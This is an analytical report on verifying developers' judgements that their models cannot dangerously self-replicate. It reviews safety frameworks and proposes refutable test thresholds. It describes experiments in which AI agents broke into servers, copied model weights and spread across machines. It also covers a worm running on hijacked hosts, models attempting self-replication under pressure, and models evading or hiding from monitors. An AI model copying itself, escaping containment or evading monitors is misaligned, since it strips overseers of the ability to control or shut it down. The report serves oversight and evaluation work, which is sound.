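# Verifying AI developers' judgements that their models cannot dangerously self-replicate

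## Self-replication, containment and what a developer claims about them

An AI system self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself, or of another model, on a computer without human help. Self-replication is dangerous when the copies also keep running and spread faster than people can remove them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all tested their models for parts of this ability. Developers describe such tests in published safety reports, where they often conclude that the model is unlikely to copy itself out of human control. An outside checker first has to establish what the developer is claiming, because people use "self-replication" for achievements of very different difficulty.

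A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them, which makes the model open-weight. On its own, a model only turns text into more text. It cannot normally read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes, so it cannot copy itself the way a program copies a file.

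To act, the model needs a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes its next action, and the scaffold carries it out on a computer, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The model and scaffold together form an agent, and an agent with access to the necessary files can copy the model's weights and start a second instance. Containment means keeping the model, its weights and its actions within the computers and permissions its operator has assigned.

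### The stages of self-replication

An agent needs a model's weights before it can copy itself. The weights of an open-weight model can simply be downloaded. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents broke into test servers and installed a model there, and a few of them, unprompted, fetched the weights from a public website instead of sending them from the first machine. A closed model's weights are on the developer's servers, so an agent would have to get past the developer's security to take them. It would also have to move a lot of data. The largest model that Air and colleagues used takes up about 119 gigabytes, and some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. At two bytes each, 5 trillion parameters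 take up ten terabytes.

A model that copies itself also needs computing power. The 119-gigabyte model needs two high-end data-centre chips, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. A smaller model that did better in the same experiment needs one chip, at $1 to $2 an hour. Nolan reports that Anthropic researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model on consumer hardware by splitting it across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, though it ran slowly.

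Then the agent has to start a working copy, which takes more than moving a file. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, counts a replica as complete only if it includes the weights, the application code and their software environment. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 copied a model's weights to the target machine in 86% of the runs in which it did not refuse, but produced a copy that answered requests in only 16%.

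The copy then has to survive restarts and attempts to delete it. Somebody also has to pay for the machine, unless the agent steals the computing power. Agents might earn money, run scams, use free hosting or spend from an account that a user left open to them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a test worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that ran its model on the machines it had taken over, so each new copy cost the attacker nothing. Black, Stickland and colleagues divide the process in nearly the same way in RepliBench, a suite of component tests that each cover one step. Its tasks fall into obtaining resources, getting weights out, replicating onto computers and persisting there.

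An AI agent can also replicate without copying its model's weights. Some agents consist of a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, plus freely available software that calls a model on a company's servers. The 2026 essay *personality self replicators* argues that such agents could spread well before any model can copy its own weights to another server, since uploading the files takes about a second. The company running the model can refuse the agents' calls if it recognises them, although the agents may then switch to another provider or to an open-weight model. A safety report that discusses only the theft of weights does not cover this kind of replication.

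### Four abilities that people often confuse

The least demanding ability is copying files on one machine. *SOCK*, a benchmark for self-replication (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), places it at level 0 of a scale that runs to level 5. The eight models tested completed 26 of 40 model-task pairs. The five tasks go no higher than level 2, at which an agent places a copy of its code in a neighbouring virtual computer, so the results don't show whether the models could go further. The agents also copied only their code or program file, so if a model runs on its developer's servers, its weights stay there.

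Installing a working copy on another machine is harder, and the difficulty depends on what the experimenters provide. Air and colleagues say that an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70% of attempts in an experiment reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). That agent already had access to the target machine. In Air and colleagues' own experiment, the agents had to break in first, and the best open-weight model succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse.

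In a chain of replication, each copy must be able to replicate itself in turn. Air and colleagues gave one agent a single instruction, and it and its copies then spread to three more machines, on three continents in all, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each target had one easy weakness and no defensive layers, and the experimenters had supplied its address. Guan and colleagues' worm reached up to seven generations in a week on an isolated network of 33 machines, which the researchers had seeded with common vulnerabilities.

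Most safety concerns are about a fourth ability, sustaining a growing population of copies while people try to remove them. A simple calculation shows why a chain does not establish it. Suppose the population would double every T days if left alone, and defenders remove half of any batch of copies within H days. With steady rates and plenty of vulnerable machines, the population grows only if T is shorter than H, and it then doubles every 1/(1/T − 1/H) days. If T is 3 and H is 10, it doubles about every 4.3 days. If T is still 3 but H is 2, it halves every 6 days, even if each copy is very skilled at making the next one. Whether self-replication is dangerous therefore depends on the defenders as well as the model, and a test on undefended machines does not measure H.

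A dispute from October 2026 concerns this difference. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported for Anthropic that small models can do many of the single steps. They forecast that such models would reach the level needed for the whole process in simplified tests by the end of the year. Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the instructions told them to spread and that the target machines required no login. Nolan reports both sides. Kurtzer's points are reasons not to read the experiment as a demonstration of uncontrolled spread, but they are weaker objections to the forecast, which is based on how fast small models have improved. Zhou and Freeman themselves expect replication to be slow, with a doubling time of days.

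### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The standard name for the wider worry comes from the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit; the team is now the separate organisation METR. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues, who worked there, defined autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

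- make money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk after the weights were leaked or stolen. At that point the model no longer needs to escape, and a thief can retrain it. A developer therefore can't answer a question about ARA by describing its security.

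ARA and dangerous self-replication overlap but are not the same, so it matters which one a developer has tested for. A model could fall short of ARA and still spread, because a worm that runs on stolen machines need not earn money. A model could also meet all four conditions for ARA and still be contained by defenders who remove its copies faster than it makes them.

Self-replication is a concern because a population of copies is hard to limit. Kinniment and colleagues ask what a system might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which could buy more hardware, improve their own scaffolds or train successors. A developer can switch off a model that runs only in its own data centre, but someone would have to find and shut down each copy running elsewhere.

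Copies are difficult to find because large transfers of weights and busy graphics processors are routine in companies that use AI. The copies in Air and colleagues' experiments also arrived and were set up in different ways. Making one took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies, they note, take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. Household devices may not be inspected at all. Hosting companies can close an account, model providers can block calls and banks can freeze a card, but *personality self replicators* describes ways round each of these measures, such as distributed hosting, a change of model or cryptocurrency. Even conventional malware can return after a takedown. Police from eight countries seized the servers of the Emotet network in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes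 Anthropic's advice to harden systems and also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

Air and colleagues think a shortage of servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right chips is probably the main limit on self-replication outside the laboratory. They did not test whether an agent could find such servers.

### Three claims a developer can make

A judgement that dangerous self-replication is unlikely can rest on the claim that the model cannot do it, that it would not try, or that it could not escape containment. Wiblin, discussing a 2026 METR report on AI companies, uses the terms means, motive and opportunity for these three factors. Developers often combine the claims, but a checker has to assess each one separately because evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

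The claim that a model cannot self-replicate is an inability argument. It needs tests in which the model tries as hard as it can, with a good scaffold and clear instructions, and in which refusals do not count as failures. Kinniment and colleagues rewrote refusals so that the agent carried on, because they wanted to measure ability and not inclination. In the experiments of Air and colleagues, GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs and produced a working copy in 12 of the other 36. Its success rate was 33% without the refusals and 15% with them. The 15% figure should not support an inability argument, because it also reflects the model's willingness. Inability arguments also go out of date. On the same task, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%.

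The claim that a model would not try to self-replicate concerns its propensity, meaning how likely it is to use a capability without being told to. To test this, evaluators must leave out the instruction to replicate and observe the model's behaviour across many situations, especially those that give it a reason to copy itself. Air and colleagues mention an experiment in which more than half of the tested models attempted self-replication under operational pressure, and a report by the UK AI Security Institute that it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. These findings are compatible because propensity depends on the situation. A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. A low propensity to self-replicate gives little protection once someone with the weights wants the model to spread, since retraining can remove its refusals.

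A developer that says its model could not escape is making a claim about containment. Most of the evidence for this claim is in the developer's computers: who and what can read the weights, which outside connections an agent has, what the monitoring catches and what happened in past incidents. Replication test scores cannot provide this evidence. Securing the weights is not enough to prevent replication either. In experiments by Air and colleagues, closed models could not reach their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead. A developer cannot make the containment claim at all for an open-weight model.

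If all three claims had to fail before harm followed, the risk would be a product:

P(able) × P(tries, given able) × P(gets out, given able and trying)

Multiplying three estimates of one in ten gives one in a thousand, but the result depends heavily on the conditions after the word "given". A model able to run a whole replication chain is probably also better at finding gaps in its containment and at recognising a test, so the calculation should not use a containment figure from trials with a weaker model. For an open-weight model held by someone who wants it to spread, the last two factors are close to 1, and the only remaining safeguard is the model's inability to replicate.

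### Three kinds of check

An outside checker can repeat the developer's tests with the same model version, tasks, scaffold and settings. Doing so can expose errors, lucky runs and selective reporting, but it will miss anything the original tests were unable to detect. Access varies even among academic experiments. Air and colleagues published their code and prompts, while Guan and colleagues restrict the worm's code and are setting up a process to vet researchers who ask to see it.

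New tests can find capabilities that the developer missed. Earlier evaluations had dismissed small open-weight models as too weak to be much of a threat, but Guan and colleagues got a different result after building a scaffold that gave the model technical knowledge it lacked. The results of new tests are hard to interpret, however. If the checker's agent succeeds where the developer's failed, the cause may be the scaffold, the task or the number of attempts, and if both agents fail, both the checker and the developer may have tried too little.

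The remaining kind of check is a review of the developer's reasoning and records. The reviewer asks whether the conclusion follows from the results, and compares the published account with logs, incident reports and internal documents. For containment, this review and tests on the developer's own systems are often the only practical checks, and both depend on the developer's cooperation.

A checker starts with the developer's safety framework, its published policy on severe risks, because the exact wording of a threshold determines what the company has to show. The checker then reconstructs the developer's argument from the safety report, claim by claim, and negotiates the access needed to check each claim. Component tests come before end-to-end tests, which cover the whole process in one run and cost more. If the model fails, the checker has to decide whether it lacks the ability or the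 test was inadequate. Propensity and containment come next, and matter most where inability is in doubt. The last step is to state which parts of the judgement the checker has verified and which still rest on the developer's word. This statement can be compared with two outside reviews from 2026.

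## Finding out what the safety frameworks require

Most developers' safety frameworks have no capability threshold for self-replication. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published frameworks, and only one, from the coding-model company Magic, lists autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as a threat. The other developers cover self-replication under a wider heading such as loss of control, set it aside for further research, or leave it out.

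Several developers have rewritten their frameworks since METR made that comparison. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Meta rewrote its framework on 7 April 2026 and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is now at version 2.0. OpenAI sets its own thresholds in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The entries below for Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and xAI describe the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

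| Framework | Self-replication and containment | What crossing the line triggers | Could an outsider test the wording? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No replication threshold. The nearest one concerns AI systems placed so that serious sabotage is plausible | A published account of capabilities, propensities and monitoring | No. The key terms, such as "plausible" and "moderate capacity", have no measure |
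| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | ARA is a "research category" with a definition and no threshold | OpenAI would turn ARA into a category with thresholds | Only in part. The definition names abilities but no setting or success rate |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers for loss of control. An example in the top tier is gaining resources against countermeasures | No deployment while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level | No. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory |
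| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2.0 | Escape and replication appear only as illustrative scenarios | Nothing for replication. Other loss-of-control thresholds trigger mitigations | Not for replication |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Two levels of "instrumental reasoning", neither of which mentions copying | Mitigations, and a halt in some conditions | No. The levels depend on what the company can rule out |
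| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy | ARA is one of four threat models, with an illustrative capability level | Strong mitigations, and a halt to development in some conditions | Not until Magic adds the detailed tests it has promised |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | "Advanced autonomy", which includes AI research | Decisions on mitigations and deployment, according to a four-step risk rating | No. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds |
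| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Loss of control is one of two risk categories | Procedures that xAI "may utilize", and a halt to deployment in some conditions | Yes where it gives numbers, but METR lists no replication threshold |

### Self-replication without a threshold

OpenAI divides dangerous capabilities into tracked categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, and research categories, which do not yet have thresholds. ARA is a research category. OpenAI defines it as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, gain the resources to keep going and grow, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The definition applies whether or not someone instructed the model to do these things.

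OpenAI's definition of ARA is much narrower than dangerous self-replication. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model could spread for months without meeting the definition. OpenAI also excludes replication that uses capabilities from a tracked category, and cybersecurity is a tracked category. In Air and colleagues' experiments, every new copy depended on breaking into a machine, which OpenAI would presumably assess under cybersecurity. A safety report's conclusion that a model lacks ARA in OpenAI's sense may therefore not cover the kind of self-replication that researchers have demonstrated.

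If a model met the definition, OpenAI's listed response is to make ARA a tracked category, so the company would write the threshold after the ability had appeared. In the meantime, it has promised to work on threat models and tests for ARA and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. A checker can at least ask for those summaries.

OpenAI treats containment more firmly, but indirectly, through its threshold for cybersecurity. It worries that a model that is good at cyberattacks and can carry out long plans without human direction might get past sandboxing (running it in an isolated computing environment) or monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. A model that reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity therefore needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. A model that was excellent at setting up copies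 of itself but mediocre at hacking would not trigger this requirement.

Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026. It defines this as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system capable of significant effects on the world, and have no feasible way of regaining that power. The framework lists two outcomes: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor its behaviour in operation. Both are failures of control that would come before any disaster, and Meta does not try to list the disasters that might follow. Neither outcome is a failure of containment, although the definition mentions containment.

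Containment comes up only in section 4.2.4, which covers risks that Meta thinks existing evaluation methods are too immature to handle. One of them is a "loss of ability to contain AI", in which a system gets past the organisation's control boundaries. Meta gives two illustrative ways this could happen:

- the weights leave through a security flaw, for example because the model copies them out itself during a test or in deployment;
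- the AI acquires computing power, money or other resources to pursue its objectives more effectively, "including through autonomous replication".

Meta acknowledges that a loss of containment would undermine people's ability to intervene, change the system or shut it down. It expects to need new kinds of evaluation and monitoring to assess these scenarios, but sets no test, threshold or required safeguard for them.

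A Meta model that copied out its own weights would not cross a loss-of-control threshold for that reason alone. It would very likely reach Meta's first capability checkpoint, which is completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Meta would then give it harder tests, which cover research ability, evasion of monitors and changes in behaviour under evaluation, but not self-copying. If the copying involved a break-in, that might cross one of Meta's separate cybersecurity thresholds.

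### The nearest thresholds

Google DeepMind's thresholds for misalignment concern instrumental reasoning, roughly a model's ability to scheme towards a goal. A model reaches level 1 when it understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that the company cannot rule out that it will significantly undermine human control without further mitigations. It reaches level 2 when the company still cannot rule this out while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

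A model would need both awareness and stealth to copy itself out of Google's data centres unnoticed, so these levels are relevant to containment. They matter little once somebody has stolen the model's weights, because the thief's copy has no developer to hide from. The phrase "cannot rule out" helps a checker by putting the burden of proof on the company, but it also makes the threshold depend on the company's confidence as well as on the model. If a checker showed that the model evades a monitor in a fifth of trials, DeepMind could accept the result and still maintain that it can rule out anything "significant".

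OpenAI's tiers for loss of control have a similar weakness. In tier 1, the model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. In tier 2, it is broadly equivalent to an expert and can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its chain of thought (its written reasoning). In tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control. In one tier 3 example, the model "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This is closer to dangerous self-replication than anything in the *Preparedness Framework* because the model grows despite opposition, although OpenAI does not mention copies. OpenAI says the tiers, except those for self-improvement, are exploratory and may change substantially.

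Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds. METR quotes its reason, that they offer flexibility while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. Microsoft's closest category to self-replication is advanced autonomy, which includes AI research, but a checker would have to ask the company whether it also includes self-replication. xAI has numerical thresholds, which are easier to check, but it describes procedures it "may" use and so doesn't commit to using them.

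Anthropic's nearest threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The systems must also be at least moderately capable of autonomous action and subterfuge, so that they could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first to models working inside AI companies, where they could tamper with their successors' training or with evidence about their own safety. Copying weights to an outside server might count as such sabotage, but Anthropic does not say so, and a checker should get the company's interpretation in writing before relying on it.

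### How self-replication lost its threshold

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, had a replication threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of capability and attached a set of mitigations, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), to each one. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level. One trigger for ASL-3 was early signs of autonomous replication, which Anthropic defined as success on half of a listed set of tasks. Anyone with the model and the tasks could have checked Anthropic's judgement about whether the model met that threshold.

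Because that policy specified details such as when to test and which tasks to use, people could also see where Anthropic had departed from it. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists the shortfalls it found after the first year: it finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with others it considered stronger, and ran some tests without basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and they do look minor.

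In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the ARA threshold with a checkpoint. If a model reached it, the company would evaluate the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but the higher standard no longer applied automatically. Anthropic also stopped setting its tests in advance and instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

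Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety framework, a complete rewrite, on 24 February 2026. The current text has thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for replication. Anthropic also separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

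Google DeepMind made a similar change earlier. Its first framework, from May 2024, had an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Later versions dropped this threshold and introduced the instrumental reasoning levels. METR's summary of its first comparison, from August 2024, gives autonomous replication as an example of the thresholds developers used. By December 2025, METR listed autonomous replication among capabilities that only some developers evaluate.

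Anthropic and OpenAI give different reasons for demoting replication. Anthropic says it chose the 2023 trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believes abilities at that level do not call for ASL-3 safeguards. This is plausible, because the 2023 tasks tested only early steps. But Anthropic does not explain why it removed the threshold instead of raising it. The removal has little effect on safeguards at present, because the chemical and biological thresholds already commit Anthropic to ASL-3 protections. It has a greater effect on outside checkers, who no longer have a published pass mark for replication to test against.

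OpenAI's reason is that the threat models for ARA are not mature enough. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It doesn't say which of these criteria ARA fails, but measurability is the most likely. Meta gives much the same reason for leaving containment out of its listed outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which examines a proposal by OpenAI for federal regulation, lends this some support by stating that metrics for loss of control do not exist yet. But the argument is weaker now than it was in April 2025. RepliBench already measures the individual steps, and Air and colleagues and Guan and colleagues have measured whole chains of copying. Existing tests would therefore be enough for a threshold based on producing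 a chain of working copies, though a threshold for dangerous self-replication would still need new tests with active defenders.

Critics of OpenAI's rewrite have focused on how binding it is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one and welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal use. But it objects that OpenAI never states what level of assurance its safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The commentary also raises moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity. Since the framework does not track ARA, the cybersecurity threshold is also the one that triggers OpenAI's safeguards against a model escaping its controls.

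Another objection is that Kinniment and colleagues meant ARA to remain a useful threshold even if the weights were stolen. The loss-of-control thresholds that replaced replication cannot serve this purpose, because they mostly describe a model working under its developer's supervision. A developer has to address theft separately, through security measures.

### What crossing a threshold sets off

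Events at OpenAI in 2026 show what difference a threshold makes in practice. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

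OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company had done by 18 August, partly because of Astra and partly because of a recent security incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also strengthened the isolation of systems that run code written by models, and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Some Astra training continued under the strictest controls, while much other work stayed paused. A checker would have to ask how the continued training fits with the instruction to halt further development.

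The framework would not have required these strong containment measures on the basis of a model's skill at replicating. OpenAI's practice is also moving ahead of its written policy. In August it promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework* to bring together monitoring, alignment and security. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and says that a framework for this is still in preparation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, makes containment in sandboxes the main measure during research. Anyone checking an OpenAI judgement should record which of these documents applied when it was made.

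A developer can also weaken the response its framework requires when a model crosses a threshold. Until April 2026, Meta's listed response to a Critical model was "Stop", and its response to a High one was "Do not release". The responses are now "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations", and in both cases Meta must show that the mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The same revision made the thresholds easier to reach. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but now it generally only has to contribute substantially, meaning that it is a material factor. The change log records both changes and is the quickest place to find revisions like these.

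Anthropic's firmest promise to delay development applies only if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors with a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by its threshold for automated AI research, so the promise has no connection to self-replication.

### The European and Californian definitions

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, signatories must define risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities, and may also include propensities or estimates of risk. At least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached.

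A signatory must therefore publish a measurable tier for loss of control, though not necessarily one for self-replication. OpenAI's tiers do not appear to meet that standard. A tester cannot work out what to count from phrases such as "nuanced situational awareness", and a tier that OpenAI itself calls exploratory is a weak basis for a finding. OpenAI's definition of loss of control closely follows the Code's wording, but its list of causes omits self-replication and includes self-improvement twice.

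California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires less precision. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the thresholds, which need not be measurable. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the kinds of conduct listed in the law, which include evading the control of the model's developer or user, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them.

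A model that copied itself to an outside server against its developer's wishes would have evaded control in the ordinary sense, but the definition covers this risk only if a single incident could cause harm on the stated scale. If many copies together did modest damage to each of thousands of companies, lawyers could argue over whether that was a single incident.

The legal threshold for harm is far lower than the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, where severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. For property damage alone, the two differ by a factor of more than a hundred. When a developer writes that a model poses no severe or catastrophic risk from self-replication, the checker needs to know which document's definition of "severe" or "catastrophic" the developer is using.

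### Writing a threshold that a test could refute

Developers can write testable thresholds when they consider a field mature enough, as Meta has for cybersecurity. A model stays at moderate risk or lower if, in every category of simple hacking puzzles, its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in ten attempts is below 75%. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a 75% chance corresponds to a success rate of about 13% per attempt, since 1 − 0.87^10 is roughly 0.75. Meta names a public benchmark as one possible source of puzzles, so an outsider could run nearly the same test and contradict the company.

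OpenAI's tier 3 example can show what the same treatment would involve for self-replication. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". No experiment could contradict this claim as it stands, because the developer could always reply that the resources were too easy to get or the countermeasures too weak. The checker therefore has to define each term in advance. The figures here are illustrative.

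| Term to settle | A version that someone could test |
| --- | --- |
| The model | The exact version on sale, at its highest effort setting, after training to remove refusals |
| Its tools | A named scaffold with a command line, and the weights of a named open-weight model to copy |
| Its budget | 72 hours and $2,000 of model use per run |
| The target environment | An isolated network of 40 machines with no security update more than 30 days overdue, and two defenders who may delete anything they find |
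| Success | More working copies at hour 72 than at hour 48, including at least one that another copy set up |
| "Cannot" | Success in fewer than 10% of runs |

Removing refusals follows the developers' own practice. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, and Meta may train one that does not refuse. Supplying an open-weight model keeps the test from depending on how well the developer secures its own weights, which is a question about containment. Including defenders makes it a test of dangerous self-replication and not only of copying.

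The full claim is that, with these tools and this budget, on this defended network, the model will produce a growing population of copies in fewer than 10% of runs. If the true success rate were 10%, the chance of no successes in n runs would be 0.9^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. So 29 runs without a success would support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. Seven or more successes in 29 runs would refute it at the same level. One to six successes would be inconclusive, and more runs would be needed.

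At $2,000 each, the 29 runs would cost $58,000 in model use, and they would occupy the two defenders for 87 days if run one after another. A checker could relax the limit from 10% to 20%, which needs only 14 clean runs, but that would support a weaker claim. Even 10% may not be low enough, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The limit should depend on how many attempts the model is likely to get once thousands of people are using it, and the developer knows more about that than the checker does.

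Anthropic has a serious objection to fixing tests in advance. Such tests may miss new risks or set the bar too low, and the best tests change so often that Anthropic did not want its board to approve each one beforehand. A model might fail to replicate on the network in the example but still succeed by renting servers with stolen money or persuading an employee to help. Training could also affect the model's result on this particular test, whether or not the developer intended it to.

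Anthropic has had difficulty with broad wording too. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026, in versions 3.1 and 3.4 of its framework, and says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February it wrote that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an earlier version of the threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like.

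A developer could keep the broad wording in its framework and publish a statement like the one above in each safety report, specifying the current tools, environment and limit. The broad wording would guard against a test that had become too narrow, and the statement would give outsiders a specific claim to refute. The developer should also state in advance what it will do if someone refutes the claim, since a refutation that leads to no action is of little use.

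No large developer currently publishes such a statement for self-replication, so the checker will usually have to write it. The checker should do this before any test is run, starting from the developer's own words, and the developer should be able to accept or correct the statement. If the developer rejects every version and offers none of its own, the checker should report that the claim is untestable as written.

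## Setting out the developer's argument that the risk is unlikely

The checker needs the reasons behind the developer's judgement as well as a conclusion that a test could refute. Safety reports rarely set these reasons out in order. Developers usually give a rating, a sentence or two of justification and many pages of test results, and leave readers to work out which results the rating depends on. Rewriting the judgement as premises and a conclusion shows which premises lack evidence.

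### From a published sentence to premises

Meta stated its judgement about Muse Spark much more strongly in an article for the general public than in its safety report. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rates the risk of loss of control as "moderate or lower", on the grounds that the model lacks "the combination of capabilities and propensities needed" to contribute substantially to scenarios in which safety tests or automated monitoring become unreliable. In the article, Meta wrote that the model "does not possess the level of autonomous capability needed to pose those risks".

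Neither sentence mentions replication. If a model could replicate but had no inclination to, the sentence in the safety report would still be true of it, because the model would lack the combination of ability and inclination. The public sentence would be false of that model if the risks it refers to include replication. The checker should work from the safety report, which contains the evidence, and ask Meta whether it stands by the stronger public sentence.

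Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) repeats the April judgement for the next model, which Meta released in July. A checker could reconstruct the argument from five premises.

| Premise | Meta's main evidence | Bearing on self-replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is above moderate only if the model could contribute substantially to one of four scenarios: AI development outpaces testing, tests fail to predict behaviour, the model disables its monitors, or it evades them | Meta's own analysis of threats | None of the four scenarios involves copying |
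| The model cannot reliably automate AI research | An average score of 0.77 on 20 research tasks, where 1 matches the best published human result | Indirect |
| It does not hide its abilities in tests | Little change in its scores under pressure, and a monitor that reliably detected underperformance on instruction | Any inability argument needs this premise |
| It cannot reliably pursue a hidden task while monitored | 6.8% success against a monitor that read its reasoning | Does not apply to a copy running elsewhere |
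| It has little inclination to deceive people or resist shutdown | An honesty score of 95.7%, and harmful actions in 1.1% of runs | Relevant only if nobody tells the model to replicate |

The rating covers only the four scenarios. Meta's framework leaves replication and escape outside its thresholds, so a model that can copy itself could still be rated "moderate or lower". To conclude from the rating that a model cannot dangerously self-replicate, the checker would have to assume that a model unable to contribute to the four scenarios is also unable to sustain a growing population of copies. Meta gives no evidence for this, and it is doubtful because a worm running on stolen machines does not have to evade Meta's monitors or do AI research.

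The evidence on hidden tasks also depends on where the model is running. Muse Spark 1.1 completed both the main task and the hidden one in about 45% of runs without a monitor, and in 6.8% with one. A copy on somebody else's server would run without the monitor.

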